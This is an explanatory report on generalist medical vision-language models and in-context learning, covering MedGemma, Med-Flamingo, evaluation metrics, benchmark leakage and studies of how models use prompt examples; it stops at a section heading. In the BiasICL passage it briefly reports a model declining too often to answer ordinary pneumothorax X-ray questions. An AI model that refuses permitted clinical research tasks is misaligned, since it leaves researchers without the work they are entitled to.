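# Few-shot learning and generalist AI in medicine: can one model be trusted across many clinical tasks?

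## What is a generalist medical AI model?

A generalist medical AI model is a single system used for many clinical tasks and many kinds of data. The same model might describe a chest X-ray, answer a question about a photograph of a rash and summarise a patient's record. Nearly all generalist models are foundation models, which developers first train on a large and varied body of data and then adapt to particular jobs. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "foundation model" to a research centre at Stanford University, which coined it in August 2021. Most generalist models are also vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input.

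Older medical AI consists mainly of specialist models, each built for one task. Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*, describe a typical case in which experts label chest X-rays as positive or negative for pneumonia and a developer trains a model on them. The model can only classify X-rays as positive or negative for pneumonia, so it cannot detect a broken rib on the same image. It usually needs retraining to handle a different task, or even the same task on a different type of data. By the time the article was published, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks.

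A user can give a generalist model an X-ray, ask about pneumonia, a rib or the position of a feeding tube, and get a reply in ordinary sentences rather than a choice from a fixed list of answers. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, use "generalist" more narrowly, for models pre-trained on general data, and put broad models trained only on biomedical data in a separate class. This report uses the word for both, as long as one model handles many tasks.

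### The parts of a vision-language model

MedGemma, a medical model that Google released in 2025 for developers to download, is a useful example because *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google built it. The smaller version contains two neural networks, an image encoder and a language model. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these weights to improve the results. The encoder has about 400 million weights and the language model about 4 billion.

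The image encoder divides an 896-by-896-pixel X-ray into patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. The model then condenses those lists into 256 image tokens. A token is a unit of language model input, usually a word or part of a word, and an image token represents part of the picture in the same format. On average, each image token covers an area of 56 by 56 pixels, so fine details such as a hairline fracture are considerably compressed before they reach the language model.

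The language model receives the image tokens and the tokens of the user's text as one sequence. It computes which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Everything the user supplies beforehand, including images, is called the prompt, and small changes to it can affect the answer. Sellergren and colleagues found that starting the prompt with a role, such as "helpful radiology assistant", could raise the scores of general-purpose models. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, MedGemma may be more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3, the general model it is built on. The language model also produces fluent text whether or not the image supports it. Mehmood and colleagues count such hallucinations, plausible findings that the image does not contain, among the main barriers to clinical use.

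CLIP-type VLMs, named after an influential general-purpose model, pair an image encoder with a text encoder. Training makes the numerical representations of an X-ray and its own report more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The finished model scores how well any image fits any sentence, which makes it useful for sorting and searching, but it cannot draft a report.

Training starts with pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns from raw material such as web text, captions and radiology reports, mostly without labels that experts wrote for the purpose. MedGemma's developers started from Gemma 3, which was already pre-trained. They retrained its image encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, then readjusted the language model to the changed encoder. They finished with two more rounds of training, one in which MedGemma imitated a larger model's answers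 to medical questions and one that rewarded good answers about images. About 98% of the 33 million pairs contain small crops from microscope slides of tissue. The 231,483 chest X-rays all come from a single US hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center.

Fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular task, which changes some or all of a model's weights. Sellergren and colleagues report that fine-tuning halved MedGemma's errors in retrieving information from health records. Strictly speaking, a fine-tuned copy is a different model from the one its makers tested, so somebody has to test it again.

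A single model with one set of weights is one of three ways to cover many tasks that Corrado and Matias (2023) compare in *Multimodal medical AI*. In another, a language model sends the X-ray to a separate radiology system and uses the reply. A hospital can then choose parts on their validated performance and inspect the messages between them, but information may be lost in those messages. Engineers can also join an existing specialist encoder to a language model through a small trained adapter. This takes little computation, but people cannot read the numbers that pass between the two, and every new version of the encoder needs a new adapter. The single model, of which Google's Med-PaLM M was an early example, has the simplest design, though Corrado and Matias concede that it could have less depth in any one field and that its faults could be harder to find. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues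 (2025) argue against the single model in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*. They note that medicine itself keeps dividing into finer subspecialties, and they expect coordinated specialist systems to serve it better than one "medical oracle".

### Zero-shot, few-shot and in-context learning

Suppose an emergency department wants to identify chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax, a leak of air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. The department has a generative vision-language model (VLM) that wasn't built for this task.

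The simplest way to use a generalist model is to put an X-ray in the prompt and ask whether it shows a pneumothorax. This is called zero-shot use because the user gives the model an instruction but no labelled examples of the task. A model pre-trained on a couple of hundred thousand X-ray reports has still processed the word "pneumothorax" alongside matching images many times, so a good zero-shot result on pneumothorax is little evidence that it can detect a disease those reports never mention. Researchers disagree about how far such abilities reach. Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, credit foundation models with a real capacity to reason, beyond matching patterns, while Muneer and colleagues regard that as unresolved. The disagreement matters because a model that only matches patterns is much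 less useful on tasks unlike its training.

Now suppose the department's radiologists supply eight X-rays they have already read, four with a pneumothorax and four without. Using them makes the task few-shot, a term that usually covers 1 to 32 labelled examples. The department could fine-tune the model on the eight X-rays, which would permanently change its weights. Or it could use in-context learning, which means putting all eight in the prompt as worked examples, each with its image, the question and the correct answer, followed by the new patient's X-ray. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so the examples affect the model's answer only when they are in the prompt.

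Researchers first saw in-context learning on a large scale in GPT-3, a text-only model from 2020, and one group built Med-Flamingo in 2023 to bring it to medical images. At 256 tokens each, the nine X-rays in this eight-example prompt fill 2,304 of the 128,000 tokens that MedGemma accepts, so they fit easily. But according to its model card, Google tested the first MedGemma mainly on single images and never on tasks that require the model to understand several, so this prompt would fall outside what Google checked. Experiments would be needed to show whether the examples teach the model anything about pneumothorax or only the form of the answer.

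### Four ways to score a model

In a hypothetical test, 10 patients have a pneumothorax and 10 do not. The model outputs "yes" for 8 of the 10 who have one, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with a pneumothorax that it detects, is 80%. It outputs "no" for 9 of the 10 who do not, so its specificity, the share of patients without one that it correctly identifies, is 90%.

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct (here 8 of 9). It equals twice the number of correct "yes" answers, divided by that same figure plus the false alarms and the missed cases, which here gives 16 / (16 + 1 + 2), or 0.84. F1 depends on how common the disease is. If the same model is tested on 10 patients with a pneumothorax and 90 without, it still catches 8 and misses 2, but at 90% specificity it raises 9 false alarms. F1 falls to 16 / (16 + 9 + 2), or 0.59, even though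 the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

F1 scores from different hospitals may not be directly comparable. Google reports that the smaller MedGemma has an average F1 of 88.9 out of 100 across five conditions in MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied its training X-rays, and 48.1 for the same conditions in CheXpert, which Google kept out of development. Much of this gap probably comes from the test sets rather than from unfamiliar patients, because plain Gemma 3 of the same size, without the medical training, drops even more, from 81.2 to 32.6. For MIMIC-CXR, Google used labels that radiologists had checked and excluded missing and uncertain ones, whereas for CheXpert it used the original labels.

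AUC, the area under the curve, applies to models that give each patient a score instead of a yes or no. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off for "yes" changes. An easier way to compute AUC is to pair each patient who has the condition with each patient who doesn't, and count how often the one with the condition scores higher. Say two patients with a pneumothorax score 0.9 and 0.6, and three without score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The patient with the pneumothorax scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC shows that the model ranks patients well, but a clinic must still choose a cut-off, and a poor choice can miss many cases.

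### The 2023 proposal

In a *Nature* article published in April 2023, Moor and colleagues gave the field its programme and the label "generalist medical AI". They describe what such models would do but report no experiments. Their central prediction is that users will be able to give a model a new task by describing it in everyday words. For example, a doctor could ask for the thickness of the gallbladder wall on an ultrasound scan, in millimetres, even if no one had trained the model to measure gallbladders. The models would also accept and produce any mix of images, text, laboratory results and other data, and would have enough medical knowledge to reason about unfamiliar cases.

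Much of the appeal of generalist models is that they could work where data are scarce. Moor and colleagues imagine a clinician facing an emerging infection such as Langya henipavirus, who gives the model the histories of ten earlier patients and asks how likely it is that the current patient has the same disease. A hospital with a new scanner could put a few example images in the prompt, where a conventional model would need retraining on a new dataset. For a rare condition, the model might have no examples at all. During an endoscopy, for instance, it might infer an abnormal connection between the aorta and the gut from the sight of a large vessel, its position and the organs next to it. In 2023 there was some evidence for parts of this. CheXzero, an early medical foundation model, could detect dozens of diseases on chest X-rays without explicit labels for them. But Moor and colleagues acknowledged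 that no existing model combined all three abilities and that in-context learning appeared mostly in large language models, so the scanner example was a forecast.

Moor and colleagues also expected generalist models to be hard to test. Developers can validate a specialist model on its one predefined use, but a user may give a generalist model a new task, such as finding any disease on a brain MRI, and nobody can anticipate every way it might fail. They wanted developers and regulators to state which uses they had tested and approved, and the software to warn users who went beyond those uses. Individual answers are also harder to check. If the output combines a cancer classification, a treatment recommendation and a justification from the literature, judging it may take a panel of radiologists, pathologists and oncologists. Any fault in the underlying model also spreads to every application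 built on it.

The article discusses the promise of in-context learning and the difficulty of validating it in separate sections, but its own example raises both. If only ten Langya patients are on record and all ten go into the prompt, none remain to test the model. Even if ten more turned up and the model caught every one, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 70%, at the 95% confidence level. In-context learning is most attractive for diseases with few recorded cases, and those diseases also provide the least evidence for checking it.

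### The models in use in late 2026

Clinicians can already give images and questions to general frontier models through ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Formal use is less advanced. In June 2026, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues described applications of vision-language models in routine care as still at an early stage, although many clinics use AI scribes that work from speech and text.

Open medical models are the second group, and MedGemma shows how fast they change. The first version could take only two-dimensional images. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding three-dimensional CT and MRI scans and whole microscope slides. On 3 December 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a successor for servers and offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new model can query patient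 records and call outside tools, and that developers have downloaded the MedGemma family more than 10 million times. It also reports that Google has published no accuracy scores for the compressed build that runs on phones. Google offers these models as starting points. According to its card for the first version, the outputs should not directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and whoever builds a product on the model is responsible for validation.

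Hospitals can also buy cleared imaging products, some of which now contain a foundation model. Regulators judge such a product against its intended use, which is the maker's formal statement of what the device does, whom it is for and who should operate it. That statement is usually far narrower than what the model could attempt. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that approved AI tools in pathology often cover a single disease group or tissue type.

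A narrow statement of a general model's purpose does not by itself stop the model from doing other tasks. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* gives the example of a model that its developers validated for summarising medical literature. Given a patient's case description, it may produce a plausible diagnosis, with no sign that it has not been tested for diagnosis. Good results on other tasks are weak reassurance. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares the situation to a medical practice considering a junior doctor with excellent examination results, and argues that benchmark scores cannot explain how or when a generalist model might fail. The practice would at least know roughly what a medical education covers, whereas it is still an open question what evidence would justify trusting the model on a task that nobody built it for or tested it on.

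## How does a medical model learn a task from examples in its prompt?

The 2023 proposal for generalist medical AI predicted in-context learning with medical images. Later that year, three of its authors helped build a model to try it. *Med-Flamingo* (Moor, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents this model as the first medical foundation model able to learn from images and text together in its prompt. Newer models have overtaken it, but the team published how they built, trained and tested it, so a reader can follow the process from an X-ray in the prompt to a doctor's score for the answer.

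The design came from DeepMind's *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), which showed that a VLM could learn everyday tasks, such as captioning photographs, from at most 32 examples in the prompt. On six of 16 benchmarks, the model beat the best fine-tuned models, which had used about a thousand times more task data. DeepMind did not release Flamingo, so Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) built an open copy, *OpenFlamingo*. Moor and colleagues continued training an early version of OpenFlamingo on medical material.

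### How images reach the language model

Med-Flamingo combines an existing CLIP image encoder with an existing language model, LLaMA-7B. Training leaves their roughly 7 billion combined weights unchanged and adjusts only the 1.3 billion weights in two components that connect the encoder to the language model. Unlike MedGemma, Flamingo models keep the image tokens outside the text sequence, and extra layers in the language model use them.

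The CLIP encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, a sixteenth as many pixels as MedGemma accepts, and computes a list of numbers for each of 256 patches. A component called the perceiver resampler condenses these lists into 64 image tokens using attention, the basic operation of modern language models. Attention compares a list of numbers, called a query, with every available item, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the items. The resampler has 64 queries, learned in training, and each one produces one token from all the patches, so the output is always 64 tokens, however many patches come in.

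Gated cross-attention layers, which sit between the frozen layers of the language model, then bring the image into the text. In a language model's ordinary self-attention, each token draws on the text before it. In cross-attention, each text token draws on the image tokens. Let h stand for the numbers that the language model holds for the word "pneumothorax", and c for what cross-attention gathers from the X-ray. The layer outputs:

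h + tanh(α) × c

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and α is an adjustable weight that starts at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the image has no influence at first, and the model produces the same text as its language model alone. Training then adjusts α to let through as much image information as improves the predictions. At α = 0.5, for instance, 46% of c gets through.

Alayrac and colleagues tested these choices by retraining a small Flamingo with one part changed at a time. They scored each version by expressing its result on each of five benchmarks as a percentage of the best earlier result, then averaging the five. The complete model scored 70.7%, compared with 66.5% without the gate. A version in which training also changed the language model scored 62.7%, which they attributed to the model losing abilities it had learned from text.

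Each text token can draw directly on only one image, the last one before it. In a prompt with several worked examples, the words of the new question can therefore draw directly on the new X-ray, but information from the earlier X-rays reaches them only through the text after each one. Alayrac and colleagues found that this restriction worked better than direct access to every earlier image. It also let a model trained on at most five images at a time benefit from 32 in the prompt. However, it means the model cannot directly compare two X-rays, the way a radiologist does by putting them side by side.

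### Training on interleaved images and text

Interleaved data are passages in which images and text alternate, as in a textbook. In a dermatology chapter, a photograph of psoriasis and the paragraph about it can help a model predict the text that accompanies a later photograph of eczema. A prompt with worked examples has the same structure, so a model trained on such chapters has practised using earlier images and text to predict later text. Training on single images with captions doesn't provide this practice, because there are no earlier examples to help the model predict each caption.

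The evidence that pre-training on interleaved images and text helps a model learn from examples comes mostly from Flamingo. When Alayrac and colleagues left out their 43 million interleaved web pages, the small model's score with four examples in the prompt fell from 70.7 to 53.4. Leaving out more than 2 billion image-caption pairs instead lowered it only to 60.9, so the quantity of data alone cannot explain the difference. *MMed-RAG* (2024) reports a similar result in medicine. LLaVA-Med, a medical VLM pre-trained without interleaved data, answered 75.5% of questions about a set of chest X-rays correctly without examples and 66.8% with them. The researchers attribute the drop to the missing interleaved data, but they did not retrain the model with such data to check.

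Moor and colleagues assembled their interleaved data from 4,721 medical textbooks with about 0.8 million images and 584 million tokens of text. They cut the books into segments of one to ten images each and set aside 5% to monitor training. The subjects range from radiology and surgery to herbal medicine and mindfulness, with only a small share on pathology. They added 1.3 million image-caption pairs from open-access research articles. Training took just under a week on eight graphics processors and covered about 1.08 million sequences, so it cannot have included every caption.

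For one sequence of images x and text y, the training objective starts from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x, y) = −Σ log p(next token | earlier text, earlier images)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token that really does come next in the book or caption. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to S, and if it gives 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The sum runs over all the tokens, so S is small when the model finds the whole text likely. Training lowers the total of two averages:

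L = (average S over image-caption pairs) + λ × (average S over textbook segments)

The number λ sets how much the textbooks count relative to the captions. Moor and colleagues set it to 1, so both count equally. Alayrac and colleagues had weighted interleaved pages five times as heavily as image-caption pairs.

The training objective contains no diagnoses, tasks or worked examples, so any ability to learn from a prompt is a by-product of predicting the next word. The objective also does not force the model to use the images. The textbooks hold about 730 tokens of text per image, and the preceding words are often enough to predict the next one. Gao and colleagues suspected this problem in their web data, where, after an early gain, the model improved very slowly on pages that mix text and images.

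### A prompt with six examples

The Med-Flamingo team tested its model on radiology and pathology questions using prompts with six worked examples, drawn at random from each dataset's training set. The table shows an invented prompt of this kind, modelled on the questions in a radiology dataset. The prompt starts with an instruction, followed by the rows in order. Each row is written as an image marker, the question, the answer and a marker that ends the example.

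| Position | Image | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest X-ray | Are the lower lung fields normal? | No |
| 2 | Head MRI | Are the lesions ring-enhancing? | Yes |
| 3 | Chest X-ray | Which lobe is the lesion in? | Right upper lobe |
| 4 | Abdominal CT | Is the liver enlarged? | No |
| 5 | Head CT | Where is the lesion? | Left frontal lobe |
| 6 | Chest X-ray | Is the heart enlarged? | Yes |
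| New patient | Chest X-ray | Is there a pneumothorax? | (left blank) |

The encoder and the resampler process the seven images separately, which gives 7 × 64 = 448 image tokens. The language model then processes the text. In the cross-attention layers, it uses the third image to process the words of example 3 and the new patient's X-ray to process the words of the last question. In the self-attention layers, it also uses all the text before the last question, including the six answers, to process that question. At the blank, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.6 for "No" and 0.3 for "Yes". It continues token by token until it produces the closing marker.

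The six examples in this prompt show the model that answers should be one to three words long, that "Yes" and "No" are common, and that a question beginning with "where" calls for a location. None of them is about a pneumothorax, so they teach the model much less than the eight pneumothorax X-rays that an emergency department might supply. Learning the format can still be useful. In one demonstration, Moor and colleagues added a written rationale to each worked example, and the model then described white spots in the wall of the aorta before naming them as calcification. They warn that such rationales may be unreliable, especially when the answer is wrong.

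Moor and colleagues' automatic scores suggest that much of the examples' effect came from showing the models what format to answer in. The scores are the share of answers that matched the reference answer word for word. On the radiology questions, both OpenFlamingo and Med-Flamingo went from no matches without examples to 20% with them. On the pathology questions, OpenFlamingo went from 0.9% to 28.8%, but the doctors who rated its answers scored them slightly lower with examples than without.

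Removing the images from a prompt's examples but keeping their text could separate the effect of the images from that of the text. Alayrac and colleagues used two text-only examples whenever they tested Flamingo "zero-shot", and Google put one text-only example in the prompts of Med-PaLM M. Moor and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results cannot show how much the example images contributed. Researchers have since tested this more directly on newer models.

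### Three sets of questions and three doctors

*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) describes VQA-RAD, a set of 3,515 questions that 15 clinical trainees wrote about 315 radiology images. The images show the head, chest or abdomen, and each comes from a different patient. The questions are natural ones that a doctor might ask a colleague, but about half the answers are "yes" or "no".

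Path-VQA is larger, but its questions are less natural. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *PathVQA*) extracted 4,998 pathology images and their captions from two textbooks and an online library, then used software to turn the captions into 32,799 questions. To make questions with the answer "no", the software swapped in a phrase from another caption. People then corrected the results, but some questions remain odd, such as one that asks where a wedge-shaped infarct is slightly depressed. He, Wei and colleagues (2020, *Pathological Visual Question Answering*) acknowledge that the set may contain errors that only very experienced pathologists could spot.

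Moor and colleagues made the third set, Visual USMLE. It has 618 problems in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, adapted from a commercial study platform. Each combines an image with a patient's history and sometimes laboratory results. They removed the multiple-choice options, so the model has to write its own answer. The problems are long, so only four examples fitted in the prompt, and the team had GPT-4 shorten those. The history alone can be enough to answer a problem. In one published problem, the patient has blood in the urine and a 4 cm mass in the bladder, and the model has to name the main risk factor. A reader can answer "smoking" without the biopsy image.

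Three doctors from one academic centre, including a board-certified radiologist, rated the answers for clinical usefulness from 0 to 10. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the models' answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated answers from the two Flamingo models and from MedVInT, an earlier medical VLM that takes one image at a time.

| Average doctors' score (0–10) | VQA-RAD | Path-VQA | Visual USMLE |
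|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Flamingo, no examples | 3.82 | 1.72 | 4.18 |
| Med-Flamingo, with examples | 5.61 | 1.81 | 4.33 |
| OpenFlamingo, no examples | 4.39 | 2.16 | 4.31 |
| OpenFlamingo, with examples | 4.69 | 2.08 | 3.39 |
| MedVInT, no examples | 4.63 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| MedVInT, fine-tuned | 2.87 | 1.23 | not tested |

Moor and colleagues report that Med-Flamingo improved doctors' ratings by "up to 20%". That figure comes from VQA-RAD alone, where Med-Flamingo scored 5.61 and its best rival 4.69. On Visual USMLE, it led the best rival by only 0.02 points. On Path-VQA, it scored below OpenFlamingo, the general model it was built from, whether or not OpenFlamingo had examples. The team suggests that Med-Flamingo's training material contained too little pathology. They report that Med-Flamingo had the best average rank across the three sets, 1.67 against 2.33 for OpenFlamingo without examples,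 but ranks don't reflect the size of each lead.

The scores offer some support for the approach. Med-Flamingo did better with examples than without them on all three sets, while OpenFlamingo improved on VQA-RAD and did worse on the other two, as one would expect if medical textbooks had taught Med-Flamingo to use medical examples. But the medical training seems to have lowered scores when no examples were given, since Med-Flamingo then scored below OpenFlamingo on every set. MedVInT's results are also a reason to be cautious about automatic measures. After fine-tuning on about 20,000 Path-VQA questions, it matched the reference wording more often than any other model, but the doctors rated it below both Flamingo models.

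Moor and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or the number of answers used to measure the VQA-RAD gain, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gain is. The word-for-word match rates on VQA-RAD are 0, 0.133, 0.167 and 0.200, which equal 0, 4, 5 and 6 out of 30, so the test may have had as few as 30 questions. If ratings typically varied by about 4 points from one answer to the next, an average over 30 answers would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.92-point lead could then be due to chance, and the much smaller gains on the other two sets would be very weak evidence of improvement.

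### Leaks in the tests and in the answers

Moor and colleagues, who developed Med-Flamingo, found that the official split of VQA-RAD was severely flawed because some test material also appeared in the training set. Lau and colleagues had picked the test questions at random, and each image has about 11 questions, so the same image could easily end up in both sets. A model fine-tuned on the official training set can therefore score well by remembering images. Moor's team made a new split in which no image or question appears in both sets. This is a fairer test, but it leaves only about 32 images for testing.

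The Med-Flamingo team also searched for evaluation images that had appeared in the pre-training data. A separate image model converted each image into a list of numbers, and the team inspected the pairs with the most similar lists. Of the 6,700 Path-VQA test items, they removed 194 that had near-duplicates in the pre-training data. They call the 6,700 items images, but the whole dataset has only 4,998 images, so they were probably counting questions. Some overlap was likely because Path-VQA and Med-Flamingo's training data both draw on textbooks. The search compared only images, so it would have missed a textbook passage that gives away an answer without showing the same picture.

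A model can mistakenly copy details from the worked examples into its answer about a new case, as Moor and colleagues occasionally saw with Med-Flamingo. Gao and colleagues show this happening in a later version of OpenFlamingo. Given four captioned photographs similar to a new one of a white dog fetching a yellow toy, the model described a yellow dog in a leafy yard with a green squeaky toy, combining details from the examples. Choosing similar examples improved the model's results on most of their benchmarks, but with four examples it lowered the captioning score on this set of photographs from 65.8 to 52.2. A hospital would naturally want to choose past cases that resemble the new patient's, but the model could most easily copy findings from those same cases into the wrong patient's report.

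Moor and colleagues call Med-Flamingo a proof of concept that is neither intended nor safe for clinical use. Every vision-language model they examined produced hallucinations, and Med-Flamingo had no further training to follow instructions or to favour answers that people prefer.

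## Do examples in the prompt help today's models read medical images?

Med-Flamingo's developers chose their examples at random, and their results left it unclear whether the model had learned anything from the example images. One of the developers, Michael Moor, later helped lead *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which clinicians wrote each problem together with examples intended to teach models how to solve it. The study compared 15 models' answers with and without those examples.

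### Examples that doctors chose

The team recruited 21 clinicians, and 11 completed the work as instructed. These were nine doctors, with an average of 6.4 years of clinical experience, and two medical students. They wrote 111 problems across six specialties and 13 types of image. Each problem has an image, a question, a correct answer and 2 to 19 worked examples. More than a third of the problems concern presentations that clinicians rarely see.

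The 15 models ranged from an open one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate language model marked each free-text answer as right or wrong against the reference, and five clinicians also rated the answers. The team also scored two rules that involve no medicine. Copying a random answer from the examples was right 27.9% of the time, and copying the most common answer was right 26.3%. These rules do fairly well because 69 of the 111 problems include an example with the same answer as the new question.

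| Correct answers (%) | Automatic marking, no examples | Automatic marking, with examples | Clinicians, no examples | Clinicians, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6 | 49.9 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion weights | 29.9 | 42.6 | 26.1 | 31.5 |
| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | 27.7 | 36.9 | 27.0 | 32.4 |
| LLaVA-Med, 7 billion weights | 21.7 | 10.2 | 22.5 | 10.8 |

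GPT-4o gained the most from the examples but still got half the problems wrong. Even with examples in the prompt, seven of the 15 models scored below the rule that copies a random answer. LLaVA-Med's score fell by more than half, consistent with the drop *MMed-RAG* reported for it on chest X-rays.

In Rabow and colleagues' results, the average gain from examples across all 15 models was 6.7 points by automatic marking and 4.2 points by the clinicians' ratings. They suspect that automatic marking scored answers too highly when they imitated the wording of the examples. They report an average gain of 8 points, but that figure matches their results only if LLaVA-Med is left out.

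In-context learning looks worse in the multiple-choice version, where the answer options came from the examples. 11 of the 15 models were less accurate with the examples in the prompt than without them. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 30.3% for the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. Only GPT-4o and two of the Qwen models improved.

Adding more examples did not reliably help either. In a closer analysis of five open models, scores were higher with two examples than with none, but longer lists gave erratic results that were often worse than using no examples. None of the five models correctly answered any numerical question or any question about an MRI scan.

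These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the SMMILE scores are a poor guide to how often a current model is right. The tests of how models use their examples are more likely to stay useful, because they show where to look for problems.

### Irrelevant examples and the last example

In one such test, the team added a single unhelpful example to every problem and reran nine open models. The average score fell from 24.9% to 22.7% with an example from a random other problem, and to 22.6% with one from the same medical specialty, a relative loss of 9.5%. The loss is small, since each score has a margin of error of around four points, and it varies by model. LLaVA-Med alone accounts for more than a third of it, and one Qwen model did slightly better with the extra example. Still, examples from the same specialty did no better than random ones,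 so pairing a chest X-ray with another chest X-ray is a weak standard of relevance.

The order of the examples mattered far more. In 69 problems, at least one example had the same answer as the new question, and the team controlled where that example appeared. Some models scored up to 71 points higher when it came last than when it came earlier. Scores were up to 47 points lower when it came first than when it came later.

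We would expect a swing that large from a model that mostly repeats the last answer in its prompt, since it would do well when the last example matches the new patient's diagnosis and badly when it doesn't. Hospitals can't apply the finding directly because they don't know in advance which example shares the patient's diagnosis. They can put the most similar-looking case last, which helps when similar images have the same diagnosis but pushes the model towards the wrong answer when they don't.

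### Copying the labels and ignoring the pictures

Models also pick up how common each label is in the examples. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested this on pneumothorax, among other tasks. They kept the number of example X-rays constant, varied the share that showed a pneumothorax, and tested the models on the same 100 X-rays each time, half of them positive. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a pneumothorax more often as the share in the examples rose, and the relationship was mostly close to linear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer too often to be scored.

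The models also learned how often each label appeared in different patient groups. In a second task, they judged whether photographs showed malignant skin lesions. When the examples included more malignant lesions in one group of skin tones than in the other, the models' rates of "malignant" answers for the two groups moved apart by up to 30 points. The equivalent effect for men and women on chest X-rays was closer to 10 points. Xu and colleagues link the difference to how easily the models can recognise each group, since the models identified skin tone accurately but were poor at identifying sex from an X-ray.

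Balancing the examples did not remove the problem. Without any examples, GPT-4o called lesions malignant at about the same rate in light and dark skin. As the team added examples with equal malignancy rates in both groups, the model began to call lesions in dark skin malignant about 10 percentage points more often. Its F1 score rose for patients with dark skin and fell for those with light skin, whether the examples came from one group, the other or both. The team could not explain why because it had no access to the commercial models' weights or training data.

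A third possibility is that models read the text of the examples and make little use of the images. dos Santos, Colombini and Avila tested this in *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025), using seven general models with 4 to 9 billion weights. They asked the models to caption everyday photographs, and for each one they retrieved similar photographs with captions and put them in the prompt as examples. Then they replaced the example photographs with black rectangles and kept the captions. Most models did about as well as before, and two of them did better on some photographs.

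The test is limited evidence about medicine. Its models are small and old, and the captions of near-identical photographs already supply most of what a new caption needs, which left little for the example images to add. The label "yes" on a radiology example supplies far less. Still, the study suggests that interleaved training teaches a model to use examples without ensuring that it uses their images. Models trained on interleaved images and text improved with more examples, as Flamingo had, but mainly because of the text. Most of those trained on single image-caption pairs got worse.

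dos Santos and colleagues also compared one model, Idefics2, before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions. The later version was better without examples but gained less from them, and ended up about 20 points lower on the captioning score. Nearly every model that a hospital could use today has had this kind of training.

### Where example images do seem to matter

The best evidence that examples can change how a model uses an image comes from *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), which again uses general images. A model shown a picture of a three-legged peacock and asked how many legs are visible often answers "two", because peacocks have two legs. The researchers wanted to know whether the model cannot count the legs or can count them but relies on what it learned in training.

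The study used 650 ordinary images and 510 in which the correct answer contradicts the usual one, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The questions cover counting, colour, shape, the direction an object faces and its position relative to another object. The study tested models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, balancing the answers among the examples so that a model could not gain by copying the most frequent one. If examples only taught the answer format, accuracy should have improved equally on both kinds of image.

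With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on the contradictory images and 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the contradictory images and lost 1.6 on the ordinary ones. In four other model families of roughly that size, overall accuracy rose by between 11.5 and 30.3 points. Models with 4 or 8 billion weights gained less, and their gains were even across both kinds of image, which looks more like learning the format.

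Wang and colleagues also looked inside some of the models and sorted the image tokens into those that represent the expected answer (the peacock) and those that represent the visible evidence (the legs). With examples in the prompt, the models gave less weight to the peacock tokens and more to the leg tokens. Blocking the peacock tokens, without any examples, raised the counting accuracy of a 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens did not help as much. The model could already count the legs, but the expected answer had been overriding that ability.

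Examples did not give the models an ability they lacked. When the researchers asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, which many vision-language models do badly, examples improved accuracy for some numbers and reduced it for others. Examples may therefore help a model report what it already detects, but eight example X-rays are unlikely to teach it to detect a thin line of air that its image encoder blurs away.

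It is unclear whether the effect extends to medical images. An organ on the wrong side of the body is the medical counterpart to a three-legged peacock. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), two examples did not close the performance gap between typical and rare anatomy for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, though two is far fewer than 16.

### One example in MedGPT-oss

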